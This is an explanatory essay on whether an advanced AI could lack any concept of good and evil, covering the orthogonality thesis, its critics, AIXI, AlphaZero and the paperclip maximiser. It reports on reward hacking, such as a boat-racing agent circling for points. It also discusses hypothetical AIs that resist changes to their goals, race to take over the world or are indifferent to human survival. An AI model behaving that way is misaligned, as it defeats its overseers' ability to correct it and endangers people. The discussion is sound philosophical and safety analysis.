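# Could an Advanced AI Have No Concept of Good or Evil?

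## What it means to have or lack a concept of good and evil

People ask whether an advanced AI could have no concept of good or evil mostly because they want to know how it would behave. Much of their disagreement depends on what they mean by "concept", "good" and "evil". Some philosophers hold that intelligence and morality are separate, so a machine could be brilliant and have no morality at all. Others think that a mind able to understand the world would also come to understand good and evil. Still others think that only creatures with feelings can understand them. Present-day AI systems complicate the question because they learn from human writing, which is full of moral talk.

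A traditional chess program can rank millions of positions from better to worse without any concept that winning could be wrong. It gives each position a score, with perhaps one point for an extra pawn and nine for an extra queen, calculates several moves ahead, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Nothing in the program corresponds to cruelty, though commentators may call a move brutal, and checkmate gets the same score even if the opponent is a crying child.

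### Having a concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but they broadly agree on what counts as evidence that someone has one. A person with the concept of cruelty can tell that tormenting a cat is cruel and that a vet's injection isn't, although both hurt the cat. She can also infer that if an act was cruel, then something suffered, whoever did it is open to blame, and there was a reason not to do it. And if she learned the word from playground fights, she can apply it to a kind of case nobody taught her, such as a campaign of anonymous messages.

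A moral concept, as understood here, is the ability to sort acts or outcomes as good, bad, right, wrong or evil and to reason with the result. It is possible to have part of this ability without the rest. A filter that flags abusive messages by matching them against a list of words may sort tolerably well, but it infers nothing and misses insults that aren't on the list. A small child may recite that stealing is wrong but not know whether borrowing without asking is stealing. Having a concept is therefore a matter of degree. People disagree about whether some feeling has to come with the ability.

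### Good, bad and evil

Most uses of "good" have nothing to do with morality. In *Badness, Wickedness, Evil and the Death of the Soul*, the Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker (2024) calls it the most general adjective of commendation and lists several kinds of goodness, including that of tools, skills, health and pleasures. A bad knife doesn't cut well, and a bad joke isn't funny. Moral badness is different, and Hacker attributes it to people who are cruel, malicious, unjust or dishonest and, by extension, to governments and companies. The chess program's moves are good in the same non-moral sense as a sharp knife. A machine could correctly call solder joints or search results "good" without ever making a moral judgment.

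The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes two senses of "evil." The broad sense covers anything bad, from a toothache or a harmless lie to a hurricane. The narrow sense covers only the most despicable acts and characters, and it applies only to moral agents, meaning beings who can be held responsible for what they do. If a machine without moral concepts killed a great many people, it would cause an evil in the broad sense, as a hurricane does. It is harder to call the machine itself evil in the narrow sense, because it is doubtful that something unable to tell right from wrong is a moral agent. The philosopher Colin McGinn reasons similarly about animals in *The Uniformity of Evil*. They maim and kill, he writes, but he doubts that they do so in order to destroy what is good, since "they just don't have the concept," though he allows for an exception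 among the primates.

The narrow concept is also demanding. Hacker's paradigm of evil is deliberately killing, badly injuring or inflicting extreme suffering on an innocent person or sentient creature without adequate warrant, or beyond what a justifying goal requires. To apply that standard, a mind needs some understanding of intention, innocence, sentience and justification. Hacker gives the example of a surgeon who removes an eye to stop a cancer from spreading, and who does no evil. A system that could measure only injury would group the surgeon with a torturer.

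### Words for good and bad across languages

Linguistics offers evidence that all human beings share some of these concepts. Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard, two linguists in Australia, have spent decades looking for meanings that every language can express with a word or something like one. Their list grew from 14 entries in 1972 to 65 in 2014 (Wierzbicka 2021, *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*), and it includes "good" and "bad". Not every language has a word for morality. But according to Wierzbicka (2006, *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality*), every language has words for "good", "bad" and "do", which are enough to express what she considers a universal thought, that people can do bad things and good things.

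Other moral words have equivalents in fewer languages. Goddard and Wierzbicka (2014) write in *Global English, Minimal English* that most of the world's languages have no equivalents for "right" and "wrong". The full list of proposed universals in Goddard's *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives* (1998) does not include "evil". Hacker notes that Latin and ancient Greek have no single word for evil, and that the ancient Hebrew *ra* means bad, wicked and evil without distinguishing them. In *Evil*, a primer for students of religion, Kenneth MacKendrick advises readers not to expect similar notions of evil across cultures.

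Saucier, Thalmayer and Bel-Bahar (2014), a University of Oregon team from outside Wierzbicka's school, tested the idea in *Human Attribute Concepts*. They took dictionaries of 12 languages that had developed in isolation from one another, including Maasai, Hopi and Inuktitut, and extracted 16,857 terms that could describe a person. They found 28 concepts that had a single word in all 12 languages. According to a summary in the newspaper Dawn (2014), these included "good", "bad", "disobedient", "ashamed", "useless" and "stupid". The result supports Wierzbicka, but the researchers point out that English "good" can mean either morally good or competent. Since they worked from English translations, finding "good" in every dictionary is better evidence that people everywhere praise and criticise one another than that they all share one moral concept. "Disobedient" and "ashamed" are more closely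 tied to morality, because both have to do with conduct that a group won't accept.

Some critics object that words are a poor guide to concepts; "let's not deify words", wrote one whom Wierzbicka quotes. English speakers understand *Schadenfreude*, for example, though English has no native word for it. Saucier and colleagues agree that a missing word reflects a community's habits more than its abilities. Wierzbicka replies that nobody could refute a claim about a concept with no outward sign, so the burden of proof lies with those who believe the concept exists. That rule is sensible for compiling a list of universals, but it can't show that people without a word for evil lack the idea. Machines raise the opposite doubt, because they may have the word without the concept. A program can print "evil" in every language that has a word for it, but that alone is no evidence that the program can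 judge whether a new case is evil or infer anything from that judgment.

### Four ways to lack morality

A mind might have no moral concept at all. The chess program is like this, and so, if McGinn is right, is a wolf.

Or it might have only a descriptive grasp of morality, in which case it could predict what people will call good or evil without endorsing or caring about any of it. An anthropologist can similarly know which marriages a village will find shameful and see nothing wrong with any of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two meanings of "morality", what actually is good or bad and what people judge to be so. Goddard breaks the meaning of "X lied to Y" into simpler parts, the last of which is "people think it is bad if someone does this". A system could store that line and use it to predict who will be angry with whom, without holding that lying is bad.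 It would classify many cases as well as anyone, but its inferences would end in predictions about people's reactions, whereas a person making a moral judgement reaches a conclusion about what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether this descriptive grasp is enough to count as having the concept.

A mind might also make sincere moral judgements and remain unmoved by them. For example, a man might sincerely believe that he ought to visit his mother in her nursing home, yet feel no desire to go. Philosophers call someone who is never moved by their moral judgements an amoralist, and they disagree about whether such a person is possible. David Hume's theory of motivation allows for amoralists. On that theory, as Bostrom (2012) summarises it in *The Superintelligent Will*, a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire as well.

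Finally, a mind might have the concept and believe that nothing falls under it. Most people today know what a witch is supposed to be and think there aren't any. Some moral nihilists take this view of right and wrong in general. The evil-sceptics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt only evil. They would keep "bad" and "wrong" but drop "evil", because they think it implies the supernatural, explains nothing, or does harm when people use it. Friedrich Nietzsche, the most famous of them, thought that the word described no moral reality and served to demonise enemies. All of these people understand what others mean by evil. A nihilist or an amoralist could get full marks in an ethics exam, which is one reason why a machine's answers to moral questions can't settle which condition it is in.

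### Goals, rewards and language models

To explain what a machine without morality would do, it is more useful to talk about its goals than its concepts. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which few people have a drive to do, but which averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. A machine's final goal could be very odd by human standards, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, another of Bostrom's examples. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition doesn't specify what the ends are, and his orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent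 it was.

Economists and computer scientists often represent goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that an agent can prefer the higher. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it weights each number by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

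Suppose an agent's utility for an outcome is the number of paperclips in it. One plan yields 100 paperclips for certain. Another has a 60% chance of yielding 200 and otherwise yields none, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 200, or 120, and the agent chooses it. If the second plan also floods a village, its score is still 120, unless the flood affects the supply of paperclips. A designer could subtract 1,000 for every flooded village. The agent would then choose the first plan because it has the higher score, but it still wouldn't have a moral concept.

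Numbers of this kind can easily represent "better" and "worse", but they fit "evil" less well. Hacker observes that a man who murders two children for fun has done more evil than a man who murders one, but is not twice as evil. He also traces the word "evil" to a root that means overstepping proper limits, and a very low score isn't obviously the same as overstepping a limit.

Designers seldom write out a whole utility function by hand. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, a rule scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's final goal may still be neither the reward itself nor what the designers had in mind when they chose it.

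Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained in stages. Engineers start with a large network of adjustable numbers and a vast quantity of text, much of it written by people. The network receives a passage and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, including sermons, court judgments and confessions. Engineers then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and with rewards based on scores from human raters, other models or automatic checks on things like mathematics and code. The early stage rewards accurate prediction of what people write about good and evil, whether or not it is true, while the later stages make the model more likely to give some answers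 and avoid others.

People who call a machine "value-free" can mean three different things. They may mean that it prefers no outcome to any other, in which case it has no goals. They may mean that it has no moral concepts, which is true of the chess program even though it ranks everything it evaluates. Or they may mean that it understands moral talk but that this doesn't affect how it ranks outcomes. A paperclip maximiser could fit either of the last two descriptions, and in both cases it would have a final goal and could pursue it with great skill.

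## The view that any level of intelligence can serve any goal

A highly skilled paperclip maximiser could exist only if great intelligence is compatible with a goal that strikes almost everyone as pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it is. In his orthogonality thesis, he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, as on a graph. Here, one axis is intelligence, the other is final goals, and each point is a mind that could in principle exist. Two equally brilliant minds could therefore have goals as different as curing malaria and counting sand.

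Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, whatever the ends, so a general who plans a massacre efficiently counts as intelligent. Some philosophers use "rationality" in a richer sense that also requires sensible ends. Bostrom doesn't object to that usage, but he wants to know what different kinds of system would do, and a machine that wasn't rational in the richer sense could still be very powerful.

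He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have very complicated goals, because it would lack the memory to store them and the processing power to act on them. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about goals rather than concepts, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be ignorant of good and evil. A machine might know more about ethics than any professor and still have counting grains of sand as its only goal. It would then understand morality at least descriptively, but nothing in its goals would give it a reason to act on that understanding.

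### Belief and desire

Bostrom finds support for his thesis in Hume's view that beliefs don't motivate action without desires. A woman who believes there is water in the kitchen will go and get it only if she has some desire it would serve, such as to drink or to water the plants. If Hume was right, a machine with no desire to avoid doing wrong could believe that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel. That would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to believe cruelty is wrong and stop for that reason.

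Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, so Bostrom offers three ways his thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own. A strong enough desire might outweigh those beliefs. Many smokers believe they should quit, and the belief gives them some motivation to do so, but they smoke anyway. A machine might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful system so unlike a human being that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, so a theory about how human beliefs motivate wouldn't apply to it.

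The most persuasive of these ideas is that a desire could override the AI's moral beliefs, because people often act against their own. It is harder to accept that a superintelligence would never form moral beliefs. If there are moral facts, one would expect it to discover them along with everything else. Bostrom answers that fully understanding moral facts might require some faculty that prediction and planning don't.

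Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that an intelligent mind can have a very strange goal. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. Given a choice between agony next Tuesday and a pinprick next Wednesday, he chooses the agony. When Tuesday comes, the agony hurts him as much as it would hurt anyone, and he minds. He isn't wrong about any fact, and he knew all along that Tuesday would come. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is all the thesis requires.

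Future-Tuesday indifference would cost the man money, though, because every Tuesday morning he would pay his dentist to postpone the drilling until the following Tuesday, and this could go on for years. So some odd preferences do harm the person who has them. This one does so because it changes with the day of the week, so a steady desire for paperclips wouldn't cause the same problem.

Hume also complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and move to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this distinction in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry of which he is the main editor. To make as many paperclips as possible, a machine has to calculate how many would result from a given plan and which plan would produce the most. Both are questions of fact. It can evaluate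 changes to its own software the same way, by predicting how many paperclips the new code would lead to. It never has to determine whether paperclips are worth having. Yudkowsky adds that the success of such a machine would be no evidence that human morality is unjustified, since the machine never examined whether it was justified.

### Constructing an intelligent agent for any goal

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, tries to show that such agents could exist. He begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. Another of his examples relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic has a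 true statement, its Gödel statement, that it can't prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent, but it couldn't both become more intelligent and succeed. Armstrong also excludes goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material, or checking what they are would take twenty years. He claims that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any other final goal.

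His argument starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI receives observations and rewards. It considers every computer program that could be producing them and gives each *n*-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. Then it picks the action with the highest expected reward. The formula is the same whatever the reward is for. If somebody can measure progress towards a goal, they can use the measurements as the reward, and AIXI will pursue that goal about as well as any agent could.

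Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculations would never end. So Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent with unlimited resources to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue some goal G. The super-agent would design the most effective machine that physics allows, which would be a highly intelligent agent with goal G. It doesn't matter that the super-agent is impossible, because the argument is only about whether the machine could exist.

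A critic can object that this assumes what it sets out to prove, because the super-agent will fail to design an efficient machine with goal G if no such machine is possible. Armstrong replies by listing what the critic must believe. For some goal G, the super-agent would fail to design the machine, and so would a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. A wealthy society determined to achieve G would also fail to achieve it, if the society itself is treated as the agent. Armstrong finds that last claim especially hard to reconcile with what is known about human beings.

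The list makes the thesis look hard to deny, but it isn't a proof, and the point about societies is weaker than it seems. Armstrong suggests that a threat might motivate a society, for example if a powerful being will destroy everyone unless they design an algorithm with goal G. But people under that threat would pursue G in order to survive, so G would be an instrumental goal for them, and the thesis is about final goals.

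Getting a reward is also different from achieving a goal in the world. According to Arbital, a version of AIXI with limited computing time can only have goals that are functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to redesign it to have the goal of making huge diamonds. An agent rewarded whenever its camera showed a diamond might do just as well with a photograph of one. Armstrong describes another imaginary agent that partly avoids this problem, a supercomputer outside the universe that computes the future course of events and advises an obedient agent inside it. He says he leaves aside the difficulties of measuring a goal.

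For machines about as intelligent as people, Armstrong has a simpler argument. If anyone has ever had a certain goal, engineers who can build a human-level AI could presumably build one with that goal, if necessary by copying the person's brain into a computer. His list of such people includes saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and people who have eaten parts of themselves. Human goals also include most of the evil ends that people worry about, so the thesis is disturbing at the human level even without exotic agents.

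### Training systems on arbitrary rewards

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung takes his evidence from existing AI systems. Most of the leading ones, including commercial language models, get at least some of their training by reinforcement learning, and Dung points out that engineers can use this method with more or less any reward. They can train a sophisticated system to excel at raising the score in a video game, or even reward it for something meaningless. Programs often find a trick that earns points without playing the game as intended, such as going round in circles forever. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016, the program skilfully circled to collect points and never finished the race, and its skill did not lead it to adopt a more sensible objective.

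This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but it depends on treating the reward as the system's final goal. In Dung's undemanding sense of "goal", saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. In a more demanding sense, training might instead give a system a goal that was only correlated with the reward, such as hitting green things in a game where the targets were green. That would make it harder to choose a machine's goal, but it wouldn't support the hope that intelligence brings good goals with it.

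Dung himself mentions some limits to the argument. Training fails if rewards come too rarely. Nobody knows whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, that would indirectly restrict its goals. It is also unclear how far the argument extends to systems that learn only by imitating examples, which some philosophers think can't have goals at all.

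### Possible, easy and likely

Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part. Yudkowsky separates possibility from difficulty more formally, with a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or defective in any special way. In his words, "the agent is as tractable as the goal."

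Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by imagining aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in responding. They would open mines, study metallurgy, and eat so that they could keep working. A machine that makes paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problems, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should be worse at solving them. Anyone who disagrees has to name a handicap that the machine has and the paid humans don't. The machine wouldn't need to be bad at reflection to go on wanting paperclips. Calling them pointless is a judgement about what is worth wanting, and the machine can forecast paperclip production perfectly well without making that judgement.

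Some goals would be too hard for an agent to make progress on. Arbital's entry gives the example of making a certain digital fingerprint of the entire state of the universe equal zero. Nobody would know where to begin, however much they were paid. The strong form of the view allows for this, because the difficulty lies in the goal itself.

The entry also considers the objection that arguments of this sort prove too much. If the space of possible minds is so vast that some must want paperclips, then some must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and one would expect those minds to be bad at engineering. Yudkowsky concedes that the vastness of the space establishes very little on its own. But he thinks a false belief about arithmetic causes errors in other calculations, whereas a preference for paperclips needn't cause any. One reader of the entry points out that some preferences do cause trouble,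 such as circular ones. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. The reader suspects that more restrictions of this kind remain to be discovered.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also doubts the strong form. In the comments on the entry, he calls 99% confidence in it "clearly crazy" if it means that agents with any goal could be equally efficient. He suspects, for example, that a large system has to work constantly to stop parts of itself from spreading for their own sake. A system with simple values might save some of that effort by letting its character drift. It may also take fewer resources to build systems that pursue certain sensory signals than systems that pursue things in the outside world.

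Christiano doesn't think a small inefficiency would matter much. In a rough calculation, he supposes that two projects are racing to take over the world and that luck commonly makes a project twice or half as productive as expected. A project with a 5% handicap would then have about a 48% chance of winning. The handicap would matter more in a longer race, where luck averages out, or in one with more competitors.

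Neither form of the thesis covers how likely an AI is to have a given goal. Shuffling a pack of cards could put it in perfect order, and that order is as likely as any other particular order, but nobody expects it to happen. Estimating what goals an advanced AI will have requires knowing how people will make it.

### How goals and intelligence become entangled

Critics of the thesis often start from moral thinking. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suspects that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. An AI without moral sensitivity might then be worse at other things too. Dung replies that this is a point about abilities, and that a machine could be the best in the world at answering "What ought I to do?" and still not care about the answer. He says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis,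 critics would have to show that a system needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Several arguments from outside moral philosophy come closer to showing this.

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, though not so much that all minds end up with the same ones. The name fits because an oblique line is neither parallel to another nor at right angles to it. Taylor denies that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, and values, which stay the same. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the writer lumpenspace, summarises one of her reasons: agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists, which changes as they become more intelligent.

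A medieval physician might have aimed to balance his patients' four humours. If he had learned modern physiology, he would have found that there were no humours to balance. He might then have tried to balance hormones, pursued health in general, or given up medicine, and his original goal would not have determined which. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that learned to hold sheets of paper together with static electricity would have to decide whether a charged sheet was a paperclip. Yudkowsky could reply that the machine might keep a rule for applying its old category to its new understanding of physics. But somebody has to supply that rule, or the machine has to pick one, and different rules would lead it to fill the world with different things.

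Beliefs and values can also be hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose that one man thinks the chance of rain is 1/3. For him, getting wet has a utility of −6 and carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 in any weather. A second man thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, but he minds everything half as much on rainy days and twice as much on dry ones. The expected utilities are:

First man, no umbrella: 1/3 × (−6) + 2/3 × 0 = −2

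First man, umbrella: 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × (−1) = −1

Second man, no umbrella: 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 0 = −2

Second man, umbrella: 2/3 × (−0.5) + 1/3 × (−2) = −1

Both men take the umbrella, and they would also make the same choices about raincoats and taxis. Someone who saw only those choices couldn't tell whether the men differed in their beliefs or their values. If behaviour doesn't determine how to divide beliefs from values, it is less clear what it means for an agent's goal to stay the same while its beliefs improve. But the calculation doesn't rule out that the two are separate. An observer could ask both men for a forecast, and an engineer who had written a goal into one part of a program and a weather model into another would know which was which.

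Most engineers don't build learning systems that way. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts two kinds of design. The first has a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a separate rule for ranking those results. Like a satnav given a new address, it can pursue a new goal if the ranking rule is replaced. The second kind learns directly which actions lead to reward and does little or no planning, like a commuter who knows by habit where to turn. It needs much less computation to run, but habits learned for one reward may be useless for another. If the whole system learned from a single reward, it may also never have learned facts relevant only to other goals. A system able to serve any goal would have to store information that could be relevant to some possible goal and give up shortcuts that work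 for its present one. Millidge concludes that complete separation of goals from intelligence is one end of a trade-off and that there is no reason to expect it by default.

When Millidge reposted *Orthogonality is expensive* on a forum, he clarified that it was about systems that can switch between arbitrary goals while they run. It does not dispute that engineers could design a system for any one goal, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. For example, a chess program can't switch to Go in the middle of a game, but programs for both exist. One reader added that large models trained on human text are more flexible than Millidge's examples, since they can pursue almost any goal that a human might plausibly have. Such a model has learned about both poisons and antidotes, regardless of which it is later trained to care about.

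Reinforcement learning works better with some rewards than with others. In the video game Minecraft, players gather wood and stone, make better tools, and eventually fight a dragon. A program that begins by acting at random and is rewarded only for beating the game will almost never receive a reward, so its training has little to reinforce. If engineers also reward it for exploring and finding new resources, it is more likely to beat the game, even though some of its rewards are for something else. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) adds that the difficulty depends on whether the subtasks along the way are rewarded, as well as on the number of rewards.

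This comes close to what Dung asks for. At least with this method, an agent becomes capable more easily by pursuing some things than others, and the things that work well are generally useful, such as resources and knowledge of its surroundings. But they aren't the designers' final goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a reward that mixes means and ends can produce seriously misaligned behaviour. For example, a Minecraft agent that gets points for iron may keep mining and never look for the dragon.

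*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an animal learns depends on what it must do to survive and flourish. On this view, stories about an AI that turns everything into paperclips are highly unrealistic, because they assume that intelligence can be completely separate from values, which is not true of any evolved mind. This is a fair description of how brains evolved, but it is less clear that it limits what engineers can make, since they can choose what a machine learns from and what to reward.

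### Selection for intelligence

The most ambitious of these arguments is a prediction about where goals will end up. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* gives an early version, in which an AI that spends resources on useless paperclips eventually loses out to AIs that spend everything on continuing to exist. On this view, giving an AI a goal is like balancing a pencil on its point. It may stand for a long time, but eventually something will knock it over, and it won't get up again.

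In his essay, Lumpenspace agrees that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, that an AI could understand morality perfectly without adopting it, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. He calls this last point logical orthogonality. But he rejects what he calls empirical orthogonality, the idea that a crude goal picked up in training would persist through realistic training, self-modification and competition.

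His reason is that such a goal burdens the machine. It has to learn enough physics, biology and strategy to defeat its rivals, while keeping its idea of a paperclip intact whenever its picture of the world changes. It has to keep treating paperclips as its ultimate goal even after discovering that this goal is only an accident of training. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals whose final goal is to become more intelligent have none of these burdens, because for them the means and the end are the same. Following the philosopher Nick Land, he concludes that if goals converge on anything, it will be on intelligence itself. Human beings are a partial example, since an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

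Yudkowsky's entry already contains a reply. A competent paperclip maximiser would see that science and computing power lead to more paperclips later, so it would put off making any and do as much research as its rivals. Lumpenspace accepts this but answers that it shows only how the machine would plan, not whether its motives would survive repeated upheavals. The disagreement then depends on how much of its resources the machine must use to keep the idea of a paperclip intact. If it needs only a billionth, selection might take an extremely long time to eliminate that idea. Neither essay gives a figure.

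The argument also holds only if competition continues. One AI might gain such a lead that it could suppress all rivals and keep whatever goal it had. The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that such a ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. Those demands would keep it intelligent, but they wouldn't obviously make it give up paperclips. A reader of the essay objected that selection may not favour great intelligence. Ants are highly successful, and software that copies itself using few resources and mutates fast might overwhelm cleverer rivals by numbers.

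To its credit, the essay lists results that would count against its argument. Researchers could, for example, look for models that keep the literal targets of their training through major changes in how they understand the world, or for agents with rigid, narrow goals that regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

### Minds that could exist and minds that tend to arise

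Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that it concerns which minds are possible, while the arguments about the drawbacks of generality, the Minecraft agents and the pressure of selection concern which minds tend to arise. Arbital's entry states explicitly that the thesis doesn't cover what a researcher would want to build, and that some designs can't accommodate every goal. On this definition, most of the critics don't dispute the thesis. Lumpenspace accepts the weak form outright, and Millidge's argument is compatible with it.

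The answer succeeds, but a thesis that is only about possibility can't by itself support the prediction that an advanced AI will be indifferent to good and evil. Armstrong recognizes that real AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, and he thinks the thesis is useful to those teams mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The strong form of the thesis would support more conclusions, but Christiano's doubts and Taylor's arguments apply to it directly, and no one has shown that an agent with an arbitrary goal would face no penalty.

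Some evidence about which goals actually arise comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which researchers represented each language model's preferences as a list of utilities and compared the lists. The larger the models, the more closely their utilities agreed, even across different model families. So in practice, capability and preferences are not independent. The researchers suspect this is because the models trained on much of the same text. If so, models trained on very different material might agree on something else. The experiment measured only the preferences that models express, which may not be their final goals.

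The critics can fairly claim, then, that some goals go with high intelligence more easily than others, but those goals aren't necessarily good. The Minecraft agent is rewarded for resources and exploration. Lumpenspace's eventual winners seek more intelligence, and he expects they may well be indifferent to human survival. Christiano is even more pessimistic about what would follow if the thesis were false. If there were a goal that a powerful AI couldn't efficiently pursue, he thinks it much more likely to be human values than paperclips.

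## What a capable system without moral concepts would look like

Millidge describes a planning system with a model of the world, a utility function that ranks outcomes, and a search procedure that looks for the best plan. Because these parts are separate, we can easily check each one to see whether the system needs a moral concept to be capable.

### AlphaZero and AIXI

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its model of the world is the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied. Its utility function assigns 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss. Since it can't calculate every game to the end, a neural network estimates the likely result from a given position and suggests which moves to consider.

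The search then tries out hundreds of continuations. Each time, it follows moves that have done well so far or that it has hardly explored, until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. It gets the network's estimate for that position and averages it into the score of every move that led there. AlphaZero normally plays the move it explored most. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the actual result and its suggested moves are closer to the ones the search explored most. AlphaZero began with random play, and within about four hours it was better at chess than Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. Its developers gave it no information about how much a queen or a pawn is worth, or about right and wrong.

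AlphaZero may manage without morality only because chess doesn't involve dealing with people. Hutter's AIXI, the idealised agent in Armstrong's argument, can learn to act in any environment that a computer program could produce. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as the agent that scores highest on a formal measure of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), still treats "Universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

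AIXI favours the simplest explanations of what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In symbols, the action at step *k* is:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that q is a program written in ones and zeros, ℓ(q) is its length, and U is a universal computer that runs it. The program takes the agent's actions, a, as input and produces observations, o, and rewards, r. The last sum measures how plausible a course of events is. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the final step, *m*. Each Σ to the left of them averages over what the world might do next, and each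 "max" picks the best response. "Argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 1,000 bits and one of 1,002. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 10 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts none, pressing the button has an expected reward of 8.

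No symbol in AIXI's formula stands for good, evil, harm or permission. Moral ideas could enter the calculation only inside one of the programs q. If AIXI operated among people, a program that predicted them well would have to predict what they say about right and wrong.

Nobody can build AIXI itself, but Hutter reports that an approximation of it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

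### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to illustrate that artificial minds need not have human motives. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he suggests this could happen if a well-meaning team made a mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine would then, without malice, turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

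Bostrom's paperclip maximiser might know a great deal about ethics. Suppose another has no moral concepts and must choose between three plans. Plan A yields 100 paperclips and harms no one. Plan B yields 110 and ruins a town by draining its river. Plan C yields 90 and builds a hospital. The agent picks B because its utility function counts only paperclips, though it may have predicted the town's fate in great detail.

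Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the townspeople will stop the factory and leave no paperclips at all:

Expected paperclips from plan B = 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 0 = 88

The agent picks A, and an observer who saw only this choice might think it had a conscience. If the risk disappears, the agent goes back to B. The two plans have the same expected value when the risk is 1 in 11, since 10/11 × 110 is 100. The agent spares the town if the risk is higher than that and ruins it if the risk is lower, without ever using a concept of harm.

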